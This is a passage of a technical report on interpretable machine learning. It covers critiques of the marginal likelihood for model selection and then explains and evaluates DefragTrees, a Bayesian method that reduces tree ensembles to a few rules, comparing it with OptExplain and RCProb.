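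FIC instead drops the prior, since the prior's effect on the total doesn't grow with N. Fujimaki and Hayashi consider it an advantage to have no settings to tune, although they concede that a prior can be a useful way to control a model. But FIC still has a hidden prior, as BIC does. Each component has its own, as wide as the uncertainty left by one of that component's points. This prior hardly matters for a component with thousands of points. For one with a dozen, the choice of prior could decide whether the component is kept, and FIC gives the user no way to change the prior.

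Lotfi and colleagues make a deeper objection, which remains even if the prior is reasonable. They argue that the marginal likelihood answers the wrong question for anyone who wants good predictions. It can be written as a product of predictions, one for each data point given all the earlier ones:

p(data | M) = p(x₁ | M) × p(x₂ | x₁, M) × … × p(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1}, M).

The last factors measure how well the model predicts after learning from nearly all the data, which is what a user cares about, but the first factors, which measure prediction before it has learned anything, count just as much. A flexible model with a vague prior can predict the first few points so badly that its marginal likelihood stays below a simpler model's, even if it predicts better by the end.

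In one experiment, Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies. They compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the first three, using the same broad prior for each coefficient. The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, and after about 50 points it also predicted new points better. But the log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the three-frequency model and 28.9 for the nine-frequency model, and it stayed higher for the simpler model until there were 297 points. When they narrowed the prior so that higher frequencies had smaller coefficients, as in the true curve, the nine-frequency model did well at every sample size.

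A larger test used 25 neural networks of different sizes, trained to classify images. With a narrow prior on the network weights, a higher marginal likelihood went with higher test accuracy. With a wider prior the relationship reversed, although the networks' accuracy barely changed. The marginal likelihood was estimated with Laplace's approximation, which depends heavily on the number of parameters and covers only one of the many peaks in a neural network's posterior, so part of the failure may come from the approximation.

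A model can also have a high marginal likelihood but predict poorly, for example when its prior is concentrated on one badly overfitted solution that gives the data a very high probability. Searching through more and more candidate models for the highest marginal likelihood can therefore overfit, just as choosing parameters by best fit can.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, which keeps only the factors for the later points. In the wave experiment, conditioning on 85 of the 100 points reverses the ranking in favour of the nine-frequency model. Choosing the model with the best conditional score can still overfit, because the choice is itself fitted to the points being scored.

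ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a response to that paper, argues that the ordinary marginal likelihood is rarely the right choice for model selection, and that a measure close to cross-validation is often more reliable when the goal is prediction. But it shows that all of these measures, including the conditional one, can fail to predict performance on new data in a simple regression problem, and concludes that the choice of measure has to depend on the goal.

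The objection is weaker when the goal is to find a structure that exists. If the true model is among the candidates, the marginal likelihood identifies it given enough data. Lotfi and colleagues credit it with recovering the true number of dimensions in principal component analysis, where choosing by best fit always gives the largest number. Simplifying a tree ensemble is harder, because a forest with a billion regions has no true small number of rules to recover. The user wants a short list of rules that agrees with the ensemble on new inputs, and held-out data can measure that agreement directly.

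## How does DefragTrees reduce an ensemble to a few rules?

The marginal likelihood can only compare models that assign a probability to the data, and a trained tree ensemble only returns an output for each input. Hara and Hayashi name this as one of two obstacles to simplifying ensembles by Bayesian model selection. The other is that there are too many possible simplifications to try them all.

They state the task formally. An ensemble with regions R₁ to R_G and outputs z₁ to z_G computes

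f(x) = z₁ I(x in R₁) + z₂ I(x in R₂) + … + z_G I(x in R_G),

where I(·) equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Each input lies in exactly one region, so only one term counts. The task is to find K regions and K outputs, with K much smaller than G, so that the shorter sum gives nearly the same value for every x.

The new regions could have any shape and position, so there are infinitely many candidates. Placing their edges only at thresholds from the ensemble makes the number finite, but still far too large to search. With 8 features and 20 thresholds on each, a box can cover any of 231 intervals along each axis. That allows 231^8 boxes, or about 8 × 10^18, and five of them must still be chosen and combined.

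DefragTrees describes each region by a list of probabilities instead of by its edges. This makes the simplified model a mixture model with a likelihood, and an algorithm can adjust the probabilities gradually without searching through boxes.

### Recoding inputs as answers to the splits

DefragTrees collects all L splits in the ensemble and recodes each input as a row s of L ones and zeros. Entry s_ℓ is 1 if feature d_ℓ of the input is greater than threshold b_ℓ, and 0 otherwise.

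The three small voting trees from the start of the report have L = 3 splits: x₁ > 0.3, x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.5. The input (0.4, 0.9) becomes the row (1, 0, 1). Six rows can occur, one for each region of that ensemble. The rows (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) can't occur, because any x₁ above 0.5 is also above 0.3.

Describing larger regions requires a third symbol, "either", besides 0 and 1. Inputs with x₁ up to 0.3 give (0, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1), so the pattern (0, 0, either) covers them all. The pattern (1, 1, either) covers every input with x₁ above 0.5. These two patterns, together with (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1), reproduce the majority vote with four regions instead of six. In Hara and Hayashi's illustration, which has seven splits, a pattern with two "either" entries merges four boxes into one.

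The DefragTrees paper treats each region of the ensemble as having exactly one row of answers. That isn't quite right for deeper trees, where a threshold from one branch can cut through a region that depends on another branch, so that one region covers several rows. The method still works because it uses only the rows that the data produce and never lists the ensemble's G regions.

### Softening the patterns into probabilities

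Hara and Hayashi replace each entry of a pattern with a probability. For region k and split ℓ, η_kℓ is the probability that a point in the region answers yes, meaning that its feature is above the threshold. The probability that region k produces the row s is then a product with one factor per split:

p(s | k) = Π_ℓ η_kℓ^(s_ℓ) × (1 − η_kℓ)^(1 − s_ℓ).

Each factor is η_kℓ if the answer is yes and 1 − η_kℓ if it is no. These are Bernoulli probabilities, meaning the probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome. If the points in the region with x₁ up to 0.3 spread evenly over x₂, the three values of η_kℓ are 0, 0 and 0.5. The product then gives half the probability to (0, 0, 0), half to (0, 0, 1) and none to any other row. A value of 0 or 1 puts the whole region on one side of a threshold, while a value in between means the threshold passes through the region and doesn't limit it.

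Each region also needs a model of its output y. In regression this is a bell curve with mean μ_k and precision λ_k (one divided by the variance). In classification it is a list of probabilities γ_k1, γ_k2 and so on, one per class. Obregon (2026) points out in *RCProb* that this makes DefragTrees probabilistic by construction. In RuleFit, an older method that predicts with a weighted sum of rules, no single rule has a probability of its own.

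The last ingredient is α_k, the share of all points that belong to region k. The full model is

p(y, s, k) = α_k × p(y | k) × p(s | k).

DefragTrees uses a model of the same form as the mixtures in the previous section, with regions as components and region membership as the latent variable. Splitting the data among K regions and estimating each region's parameters gives a likelihood, which the raw ensemble lacks.

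The product for p(s | k) treats the answers within a region as independent, although answers about the same feature depend on each other. Suppose that in some region 70% of points have x₁ above 0.3 and 50% have x₁ above 0.5. The model gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to x₁ being above 0.5 but not above 0.3, which is impossible. If an ensemble has 40 thresholds close together on one feature, their answers nearly always agree, but the model counts them as 40 separate pieces of evidence. The model therefore treats two inputs on opposite sides of those 40 thresholds as much more different than two inputs separated by a single threshold, so the regions depend on how densely the thresholds are packed as well as on where they are.

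The model describes the inputs as well as the outputs, and the inputs supply most of the terms in the likelihood. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees with six full levels of splits has 500 × 63 = 31,500 splits, so each data point contributes 31,500 factors for its answers at those splits and one for its output. In a two-class problem, a region that contains only one class gains at most ln 2, or about 0.69, in log-likelihood per point over a region with an even mix. Making a single evenly divided answer certain gains exactly as much. When there are many splits, the regions are therefore mostly groups of similar inputs, and the outputs have limited influence on the boundaries.

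### Predicting with the fitted model

For a new input with row s, an exact Bayesian prediction would weight each region's outputs by the region's probability given s and choose the most probable output overall. Hara and Hayashi consider this too demanding to compute and use two steps instead. They first pick the region k with the highest α_k × p(s | k), then return that region's most probable output, which is the mean μ_k in regression or the most likely class in classification.

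The shortcut of using only the most probable region can change the prediction. If three regions have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 given s, and only the most probable one favours class 0, the shortcut predicts class 0. Averaging over the regions would instead give class 1 a probability of 0.6, if each region gave its favoured class probability 1. The advantage of the shortcut is that every prediction comes from one region, which readers can look up.

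### The objective and the two alternating steps

If K were known, ordinary expectation-maximisation (EM) could fit the model. To choose K as well, Hara and Hayashi use FAB inference, the algorithm from the previous section that starts with too many components and removes the ones it doesn't need. The quantity it maximises is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, apart from terms that stay bounded as the data grow:

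Σ_n Σ_k q_nk ln[α_k p(y_n | k) p(s_n | k)] − ω Σ_k ln(N_k + 1) + H(q).

Here q_nk is the probability that point n belongs to region k, N_k is the sum of q_nk over all points and so the expected number of points in region k, and H(q) is the entropy of the memberships. The first part measures the fit. The middle part is the penalty, with weight

ω = (D_out + L + 1) / 2,

where D_out is the number of output parameters in each region. It is 2 in regression, for μ_k and λ_k, and equals the number of classes in classification. The L counts the η_kℓ, and the 1 stands for the region's share α_k.

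The weight comes from Laplace's method, applied to one region at a time as in the previous section. Each of the region's D_out + L + 1 parameters, including its share, adds half of ln N_k to the penalty. Because the memberships are uncertain, Hara and Hayashi replace the average of ln N_k with the logarithm of one plus the average of N_k. This can only make the penalty larger, and it keeps the penalty finite for an empty region. They also drop the terms that don't grow with the number of points. That step is doubtful where a fitted probability reaches 0 or 1, because the second derivative can then be infinite.

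FAB starts from random values and alternates between two steps. The E-step updates the memberships:

q_nk ∝ α_k × p(y_n | k) × p(s_n | k) × exp(−ω / (N_k + 1)),

scaled so that each point's memberships add up to 1. The N_k on the right comes from the previous update, so the algorithm repeats this step until the memberships settle. The M-step then re-estimates each region from its members, counting point n with weight q_nk:

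- η_kℓ becomes the share of the region's points that answer yes to split ℓ.
- μ_k becomes the average output of the region's points, and 1/λ_k the variance of their outputs around it.
- In classification, γ_kc becomes the share of the region's points in class c.
- α_k becomes N_k / N, where N is the number of data points.

Each of these is a simple average, so the M-step needs no numerical search.

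The E-step can have more than one best solution, although Hara and Hayashi describe it as a concave problem with a single best solution that the repeated updates are sure to find. The penalty term −ω ln(N_k + 1) is convex, so the problem isn't concave in general. Suppose two regions fit the same ten points equally well and ω is 11.5. Splitting the points evenly gives a score of −23 ln 6 + 10 ln 2, or about −34.3, while giving all ten to either region gives −11.5 ln 11, or about −27.6. The problem therefore has at least two equally good solutions, and the starting values determine which one the updates approach. Each update still raises the bound or leaves it unchanged.

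### How surplus regions disappear

The exponential factor in the E-step removes regions by shrinking their weights, most strongly for regions with few points. With L = 20 splits in regression, ω is (2 + 20 + 1)/2 = 11.5, so the factor is exp(−11.5/6) ≈ 0.15 for a region with 5 points and exp(−11.5/251) ≈ 0.96 for one with 250.

Suppose both regions fit all 255 points equally well. After one E-step, the small region has about 0.8 expected points, because its prior share was low and its factor is much smaller. The M-step lowers its share to match, and the next E-step leaves it with about 0.001 expected points. The algorithm then deletes it, with practically no effect on the objective.

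The same thing happens more slowly to regions of similar size. The smaller of the two identical components in the previous section took about 800 rounds to disappear, but with ω = 11.5 it would take about 70.

The penalty grows with the size of the ensemble because each split adds a parameter to every region. The table gives the factor for regression at three values of L.

| Points in the region | L = 20 | L = 200 | L = 2,000 |
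|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.00000005 | practically 0 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.000000003 |
| 250 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A region of 50 points can still survive in a large ensemble. The fit to the answers also grows with L, since p(s | k) has one factor per split. When L is large, ω is close to L/2, so a region of N_k points loses about 1/(2(N_k + 1)) in log-likelihood per split for each of its points, or about 0.01 for 50 points. The region survives if its probabilities predict its members' answers better than a much larger competing region's probabilities do, by more than this amount on average. A compact group of similar inputs can easily meet this condition.

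The user chooses only a starting number of regions, K_max. Hara and Hayashi suggest leaving it at a constant such as 10 instead of tuning it, but Obregon, in a comparison of rule-extraction methods, searched over caps of 4, 8 and 16 rules for DefragTrees. Since FAB can remove regions but never adds them, a cap of 4 prevents it from finding a longer list, however strongly the data favour one.

### Restarts and running cost

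Different random starting values can lead to solutions with different numbers of rules. Hara and Hayashi therefore run the algorithm several times and keep the best result.

A Japanese tutorial, *決定木ベースの機械学習モデル(Random Forests, XGBboost)からdefragTreesを利用して一目でわかるルールの抽出を試みる。* (2019), applied DefragTrees to a random forest of 500 trees, trained on 1,000 generated points with 110 features and two classes in proportions of about 70 to 30. It ran DefragTrees 20 times with K_max = 10. Thirteen runs ended with two rules, five with three and two with one. All 20 had a training error of 0.30, the same as always predicting the more common class. The code kept the first run, which had two rules, although two other runs reached the same error with one rule.

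This outcome is consistent with choosing the run with the lowest training error, and the first such run if several tie. If so, the penalty acts only within a run. Training error doesn't penalise extra rules, so the number of rules in the final list wouldn't necessarily be the one with the highest approximate marginal likelihood. All the rules in the chosen run predicted class 0, as did the default for points that no rule covers, so the output was a constant model written as two rules.

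Each round computes p(s_n | k) for every point and region, which takes one multiplication per split, so the work is proportional to K × L × N. With 10 regions, 31,500 splits and 10,000 points, that is about 3 billion multiplications per round. At the tutorial's settings of up to 100 rounds and 20 restarts, the total could reach 6 trillion, although the work shrinks as regions disappear. The table of answers would have 315 million entries. The amount of computation doesn't depend on G, so an ensemble with billions of regions takes no more work to simplify than one with thousands if both have the same number of splits.

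### Reading conditions from the fitted probabilities

Once the algorithm has converged, each region's probabilities give its conditions. If η_kℓ is 1, the rule includes "feature d_ℓ is greater than b_ℓ". If it is 0, the rule includes "feature d_ℓ is at most b_ℓ". A value between 0 and 1 adds no condition. The table shows made-up values for two regions and two features.

| Split | Region A: probability | Region A: condition | Region B: probability | Region B: condition |
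|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0.2 | 1 | x₁ > 0.2 | 0.55 | none |
| x₁ > 0.5 | 0.60 | none | 0.30 | none |
| x₁ > 0.8 | 0 | x₁ ≤ 0.8 | 0.10 | none |
| x₂ > 0.4 | 1 | x₂ > 0.4 | 0 | x₂ ≤ 0.4 |
| x₂ > 0.7 | 0.45 | none | 0 | x₂ ≤ 0.7 |

Region A becomes "0.2 < x₁ ≤ 0.8 and x₂ > 0.4". Region B becomes "x₂ ≤ 0.4", which makes the condition x₂ ≤ 0.7 redundant. Hara and Hayashi prune unnecessary conditions after the fit. In an earlier draft, they listed this as an open issue, because FAB is designed to remove redundant parts and ideally would do the pruning too.

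The probabilities are averages over the region's points, so a value of 1 means that every point is above the threshold. The rule is therefore the tightest box around those points that the ensemble's thresholds allow. If one of 200 points lies below the threshold, the probability is 0.995 and the condition is dropped, unless the software treats values that close to 1 as 1. Conditions can also reflect where the training points happened to lie and have little to do with the output. For example, the documentation of Hara and Hayashi's code, *defragTrees*, shows a rule for a two-feature problem with the condition x₂ ≥ 0.013755, which excludes only a thin strip along the edge of the data.

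Unlike the leaves of a tree, these boxes can overlap or leave gaps in the input space. In the table, the input (0.1, 0.9) is in neither region. The code handles gaps by adding an "Otherwise" line with a default output. One example in its documentation, based on a boosted ensemble, has four rules, one for each quarter of a square, with outputs close to 0 or 1. The boundaries don't quite meet. For instance, the two rules for low x₂ require it to be below 0.500868, and the two for high x₂ require at least 0.502093. If the inputs are spread evenly over the unit square, about 0.4% of them fall in the gaps. The code reports that the rules cover 99.5% of the test points.

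Overlaps are more of a problem for a reader. In the tutorial's random forest example, 94.2% of the points satisfied more than one rule. The fitted model chooses between rules by comparing probabilities, but the printed list omits them. Suppose one rule has the single condition x₁ ≤ 0.5 and another x₂ ≤ 0.5, and their regions have equal shares. The splits are again x₁ > 0.3, x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.5, with probabilities (0.4, 0, 0.5) for the first region and (0.7, 0.5, 0) for the second. The input (0.4, 0.2) has the answers (1, 0, 0) and satisfies both rules. The first region gives these answers the probability 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the second 0.7 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.35, so the model uses the second rule. A reader who has only the two conditions can't tell which rule the model uses. This matters when the overlapping rules predict different classes, but not when their outputs are nearly the same.

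### The 2016 workshop version

Hara and Hayashi presented an earlier version of the method at a 2016 workshop on interpretability. It already had the recoded inputs and the Bernoulli probabilities, but the user had to set the number of rules, K. Hara and Hayashi set K to 4 in both experiments and listed choosing it automatically as an open issue.

The workshop version aimed to imitate the ensemble. It kept two models, the ensemble for prediction and a small one for interpretation, and made the small model as close as possible to the ensemble in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another, and it is zero if they are the same. The ensemble gives exactly one output z and one row s for each input x, so minimising the divergence amounts to maximising the average of

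ln q(z, s | x), where q(z, s | x) = Σ_k q(k | x) q(z | k) q(s | k),

over a sample of inputs. The ensemble itself supplies z. The method needs no true outcomes at this stage, so it can use any inputs, including ones that nobody has labelled. In the experiments, Hara and Hayashi trained the ensemble on one set of data, fitted the small model on a second set and tested it on a third. For a dataset on the heating needs of 768 simulated buildings, the proportions were 40%, 30% and 30%.

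The other difference is how the model assigns an input to a region. The workshop model has a gate, q(k | x), which scores each region with a weighted sum of the L answers and turns the scores into probabilities. There is no simple formula for the best weights, so every M-step has to fit them by multinomial logistic regression, a standard classification model. The later version replaces the L weights of each region with a single share α_k, which reduces the number of parameters from 168 to 92 for regression with K = 4 and L = 20. The rules also describe the later model more faithfully. In the workshop version, the gate weights helped determine an input's region, but the printed conditions came from the separate probabilities η_kℓ, so the two could disagree. In the later version, the probabilities behind the conditions also determine the region at prediction time, together with the shares.

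### Does it fit the labels or the ensemble's predictions?

The workshop version of DefragTrees fits the ensemble's predictions, but the final paper is unclear about whether the later version does too. The paper's formal task is to match the ensemble's output for every input. In the abstract published in 2018, Hara and Hayashi look for a representation "essentially equivalent to the original one", which suggests fidelity, using an algorithm "maintaining the prediction performance", which suggests accuracy. The notation is also unclear, since y stands for the ensemble's output in the definition of ensembles but for the output in the "training data" in the algorithm. One appendix still uses z, the workshop version's symbol for the ensemble's output, in formulas where another uses y.

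The main function in the *defragTrees* code takes the inputs X, the outputs y, an array called the splitter, and K_max. Each row of the splitter contains only a feature and a threshold. Ready-made functions extract this array from ensembles trained with several common software packages. The algorithm never receives the leaf values, the tree weights or the information about which splits share a path. The function also has no argument for the ensemble's predictions, so the algorithm uses them only if the user passes them as y.

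Hara and Hayashi appear to pass the labels in the documented examples, which simplify three ensembles trained on the same example data: a boosted ensemble from XGBoost, a random forest from R and a boosted ensemble from scikit-learn. The first two produce four rules each, with slightly different thresholds, but the outputs of the corresponding rules are identical to six decimal places (−0.004994, 0.008739, 0.991090 and 0.997496). The default output, 0.512809, is the same for all three. A boosted ensemble and a random forest make different predictions, and their averages over a region would almost certainly differ within six decimals. The outputs would be identical if the rules averaged the same labels over the same points. The code in the Japanese tutorial also passes the class labels.

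As published and documented, DefragTrees fits a small mixture model to the labelled data and takes only the candidate thresholds from the ensemble, so its rules may not be faithful to the ensemble's predictions. For example, swapping the classes in every leaf of a two-class forest reverses its answer for every input but leaves its splits unchanged. With the same data and the same random starts, DefragTrees would return the same rules for both forests. If those rules agreed with the original forest on 95% of inputs, they would agree with the altered one on 5%.

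Nobody would deploy such a forest, and on ordinary data the rules should resemble the ensemble because both approximate the same outcomes. But the resemblance is indirect, and accuracy only loosely constrains how closely the two match. The method never observes the ensemble's mistakes, so it can't distinguish a systematic mistake the ensemble makes from one it doesn't make. Rules fitted to the labels are therefore unsuitable for an auditor who wants to find such mistakes.

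Replacing the training labels with the ensemble's predictions on the same rows would change little for a fully grown random forest, because the two are nearly identical. It would change more for boosted ensembles that stop early, for forests of shallow trees and for data with noisy labels, where a good ensemble shouldn't reproduce every label.

A user who wants to explain an ensemble can pass its predictions as y, with no other change to the call, which restores the aim of the workshop version. The inputs then need no labels, so the user can generate as many as the computer can handle, including unusual cases where the ensemble's behaviour is in doubt. A user who wants to replace the ensemble has a reason to pass the true labels, because the rules are then not fitted directly to the ensemble's errors.

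## How well does DefragTrees work?

Hara and Hayashi tested DefragTrees in their 2016 workshop paper, with the number of rules fixed at four, and again in 2017, with the number chosen automatically. Both times it produced very short rule lists with moderate errors. Developers of competing methods tested it in 2021 and 2026, and it generally agreed with the ensemble less often than the other methods did. In the 2026 test, by far the largest, a plain decision tree also predicted much better than DefragTrees.

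### The 2016 workshop experiments

In the first experiment, Hara and Hayashi drew 1,000 points uniformly from a unit square. The output was 1 if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. This gives four true regions, arranged like a two-by-two checkerboard. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, divided the square into 744 regions. The simplified model recovered the four true ones, with a test error of 0.02 compared with 0.01 for the ensemble. These are probably mean squared errors, in which case the noise alone contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and the ensemble was about as accurate as any model could be. A single decision tree, with its size set by cross-validation, also reached 0.01 but needed 15 rules.

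The results were much weaker for predicting the heating load of simulated buildings. The mean squared error was 0.22 for XGBoost and 20.19 for the four rules, so a typical prediction was off by about 4.5 units instead of 0.5. Three of the rules covered buildings with low heating loads and had similar outputs (12.18, 13.41 and 14.54), and one of these rules lay entirely inside another. The fourth rule predicted 31.42 for every building with a relative compactness of at least 0.75. In 2017, DefragTrees divided the buildings with high loads into two groups that averaged 28.17 and 37.38, so a single output for both was probably far off for many of them. Using three rules for nearly equal outputs is consistent with a model whose likelihood comes mostly from the inputs.

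Hara and Hayashi compared these rules with a decision tree that had 37 rules and an error of 168.19, which is too large to be credible. The heating loads have a standard deviation of about 10, so predicting the average load for every building would give an error of about 100.

The tree's printed rules also contain impossible thresholds. One rule requires a relative compactness below 624.75, but relative compactness is a ratio, and the 2017 rules split it at values between 0.65 and 0.84. In those rules, 624.75 is a threshold for surface area, the next feature in the dataset's list. The tree also splits roof area at 5.25, a threshold for overall height, and surface area at 306.25, a threshold for wall area. Each feature name seems to be one column too early. A labelling mistake in the printed rules wouldn't explain the huge error, but a shift in the data columns between training and testing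 could. Either way, this comparison isn't evidence that DefragTrees beats a single tree.

### Six datasets in 2017

Hara and Hayashi published the current method at a conference in 2018, but the figures here come from the version they released in March 2017. The experiments used two artificial datasets and four real ones. Synthetic1 is the earlier checkerboard as a two-class problem with 10% of the labels flipped. Synthetic2 has a curved boundary between the classes, which boxes can only approximate. Spambase (spam email), MiniBooNE and Higgs (both from particle physics) are also two-class problems, and Energy is the heating-load data.

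The experiments used ten random draws of each dataset and random forests of 100 trees. DefragTrees started with 10 rules, ran from 20 random starting points and kept the run with the smallest training error. The penalty on extra rules is therefore not used to choose between runs, as the Japanese tutorial's output suggested.

They compared DefragTrees with four other methods:

- inTrees, which selects and prunes rules taken from the trees.
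- Node Harvest, which combines the shallow parts of the trees.
- Born-again trees, in a 1996 version by Leo Breiman and Nong Shang.
- An ordinary decision tree of depth 2, which has four rules.

DefragTrees produced 3 to 10 rules. inTrees and Node Harvest produced roughly 30 to 100, and born-again trees sometimes produced more than 100. In Hara and Hayashi's checkerboard example, DefragTrees found 4 regions, the born-again tree 37 and inTrees 60. In their example with a curved boundary, DefragTrees found 7, the born-again tree 15 and inTrees 52.

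The methods with more rules usually made fewer mistakes. inTrees and born-again trees tended to have the smallest test errors, the depth-2 tree had the largest on most datasets, and DefragTrees tended to be in between. Hara and Hayashi consider this a good trade-off between accuracy and the number of rules. But the depth-2 tree was at a disadvantage on the checkerboard. Four leaves can describe that pattern exactly, but the standard algorithm picks each split by its immediate benefit, and no single split helps separate the classes.

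The errors are measured against the true labels, since the plots also show an error for the forest itself. The experiments therefore measured the rules' accuracy but not their fidelity to the forest. Hara and Hayashi conclude from the small errors that the rules "explain the original tree ensemble adequately", but this doesn't follow, because accuracy only loosely limits how much the rules can disagree with the forest.

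They also counted how many rules each test point satisfied, ideally one, and compared the average time per restart for FAB and ordinary EM.

| Dataset | Features | Training points | Rules per point: DefragTrees | Rules per point: inTrees | Rules per point: Node Harvest | FAB, seconds | EM, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic1 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.01 | 4.65 | 3.53 | 2.59 | 21.4 |
| Synthetic2 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 3.73 | 8.78 | 4.03 | 30.1 |
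| Spambase | 57 | 1,000 | 1.60 | 5.39 | 12.4 | 3.07 | 81.2 |
| MiniBooNE | 50 | 5,000 | 2.51 | 6.25 | 17.9 | 280 | 1,459 |
| Higgs | 28 | 5,000 | 1.56 | 5.53 | 9.42 | 149 | 603 |
| Energy | 8 | 384 | 0.95 | 3.30 | 3.61 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

DefragTrees' rules overlap much less than those of the other two methods on every dataset. They barely overlap on the artificial data, but a MiniBooNE point satisfied 2.5 of them on average. On Energy the average was 0.95, so at least 5% of the test buildings satisfied no rule.

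The EM times cover ten fits, one for each K from 1 to 10. Hara and Hayashi describe FAB as 5 to 20 times faster, but their times give ratios from about 4 on Higgs to 26 on Spambase. The full 20 restarts would take just over an hour and a half on MiniBooNE, even with only 5,000 training points. Hara and Hayashi also plotted FAB's test errors next to EM's for each K, and judged that FAB found an appropriate number of rules.

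### The heating-load rules

The best-known example of DefragTrees' output is a set of four rules for the Energy data, which Hara and Hayashi printed next to the other methods' rules. The depth-2 tree's four rules are very similar.

| DefragTrees rule | Heating load | Depth-2 tree rule | Heating load |
|---|---|---|---|
| height < 5.25, wall area < 306.25 | 12.33 | surface area ≥ 673.75, glazing area < 0.17 | 11.21 |
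| height < 5.25, wall area ≥ 318.50 | 14.39 | surface area ≥ 673.75, glazing area ≥ 0.17 | 14.53 |
| height ≥ 5.25, wall area < 330.75 | 28.17 | surface area < 624.75 | 28.17 |
| height ≥ 5.25, wall area ≥ 343.00 | 37.38 | 624.75 ≤ surface area < 673.75 | 37.38 |

The DefragTrees rules are easy to read. Low buildings need little heating and tall ones need more, and within each group the load rises with wall area. The other methods needed more rules than DefragTrees, with 66 for the born-again tree, 23 for inTrees and 10 for Node Harvest.

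But the depth-2 tree did about as well without a forest. It gives the same two averages as DefragTrees for the high-load buildings, so it almost certainly found the same two groups and described them by surface area instead of height and wall area. The data contain only 12 building shapes, so different measurements can pick out the same buildings. The tree splits the low-load buildings by glazing area, which separates their averages more (11.21 and 14.53) than DefragTrees' split by wall area does (12.33 and 14.39).

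The matching averages are further evidence that DefragTrees fits the labels. An ordinary decision tree averages the true heating loads in each leaf. If DefragTrees had averaged the forest's predictions instead, its outputs would probably have differed from the tree's, at least in the second decimal.

### A comparison with OptExplain

Zhang, Hóu and colleagues (2021) later compared DefragTrees with their own method, OptExplain, in *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning*. OptExplain filters the forest's rules and lets the remaining ones vote. The criteria were fidelity and size, measured as the total number of conditions in all rules. They trained forests of 100 trees, up to 10 levels deep, on 70% of each dataset, measured fidelity on the other 30%, and repeated this for ten random draws of the data. They ran OptExplain with two settings, one that weighted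 fidelity and size equally and another that favoured fidelity.

| Dataset | Fidelity: DefragTrees | Fidelity: OptExplain, equal weights | Fidelity: OptExplain, favouring fidelity | Conditions: DefragTrees | Conditions: OptExplain, equal weights | Conditions: OptExplain, favouring fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 81.9% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 65.5 | 37.2 | 43.2 |
| Credit | 85.0% | 94.2% | 94.6% | 8.7 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
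| Diabetes | 74.8% | 85.8% | 88.3% | 14.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| German | 69.8% | 87.3% | 88.7% | 5.4 | 19.0 | 50.2 |
| Spambase | 91.7% | 91.6% | 92.9% | 82.0 | 22.0 | 40.6 |

DefragTrees averaged about 81% fidelity over the five datasets, while OptExplain averaged 89% or 91%, depending on the setting. DefragTrees' worst result, 69.8%, was on the German credit data, where 70% of the applicants are good risks. If the forest also classified about 70% of applicants as good, a model that always predicted "good" would match the forest about as often as DefragTrees did.

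DefragTrees did best on Spambase, but its rules there had 82 conditions in total. If it kept to its usual maximum of ten rules, the rules averaged at least eight conditions each. Going by Piltaver and colleagues' results on question depth, such a list could be hard to use even though it has few rules.

DefragTrees was also slower on three of the five datasets. On Adult it took 5,797 seconds, compared with 1,949 for OptExplain. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many restarts or what maximum number of rules they used, and both settings affect its speed and results.

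OptExplain's rules are harder to apply than the number of conditions suggests, because several can hold for the same case and the reader then has to add up their weighted votes. Zhang and colleagues also created one of the two methods they compared, and they tuned OptExplain for the same combination of fidelity and size that they reported.

### The 2026 benchmark

Obregon included DefragTrees in the evaluation of RCProb, a method that merges rules from different trees and attaches smoothed probabilities to them. The evaluation used 23 public classification datasets with 90 to 17,898 records and 4 to 57 features. Eighteen have two classes, and five have three to nine. In the most unbalanced dataset, the larger class is 28.5 times the size of the smaller.

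Obregon split each dataset into five parts and tested models on each part after training them on the other four, doing this three times with different splits. This gave 15 held-out evaluations for each kind of ensemble on each dataset. Within each training set, Obregon used a further cross-validation to choose the number of trees in the ensemble (50, 100 or 250) and their maximum depth (3 to 6).

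RCProb, its predecessor RuleCOSI+, inTrees and DefragTrees each simplified the same ensembles. For comparison, Obregon also fitted a single decision tree to the training data without using the ensemble. The tables give averages over the 23 datasets. Macro-F1 is computed against the true labels. Log-loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct class, so lower is better.

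Results for random forests:

| Method | Macro-F1 | Fidelity | Log-loss | Rules | Conditions in total | Conditions per rule | Seconds to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forest itself | 0.851 | – | 0.297 | – | – | – | – |
| Decision tree | 0.828 | – | 1.684 | 27.8 | 214.7 | 4.5 | 0.01 |
| RCProb | 0.828 | 0.916 | 0.443 | 20.0 | 111.9 | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 0.834 | 0.909 | 1.900 | 35.8 | 149.0 | 3.4 | 13.0 |
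| inTrees | 0.778 | 0.882 | 0.721 | 14.9 | 42.7 | 2.6 | 22.0 |
| DefragTrees | 0.545 | 0.762 | 0.656 | 3.2 | 18.2 | 4.9 | 6.2 |

Results for boosted trees (the decision tree doesn't depend on the ensemble, so its row is the same):

| Method | Macro-F1 | Fidelity | Log-loss | Rules | Conditions in total | Conditions per rule | Seconds to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boosted trees themselves | 0.859 | – | 0.424 | – | – | – | – |
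| Decision tree | 0.828 | – | 1.684 | 27.8 | 214.7 | 4.5 | 0.01 |
| RCProb | 0.829 | 0.910 | 0.494 | 14.5 | 72.1 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 0.838 | 0.920 | 1.695 | 25.7 | 95.8 | 3.1 | 6.8 |
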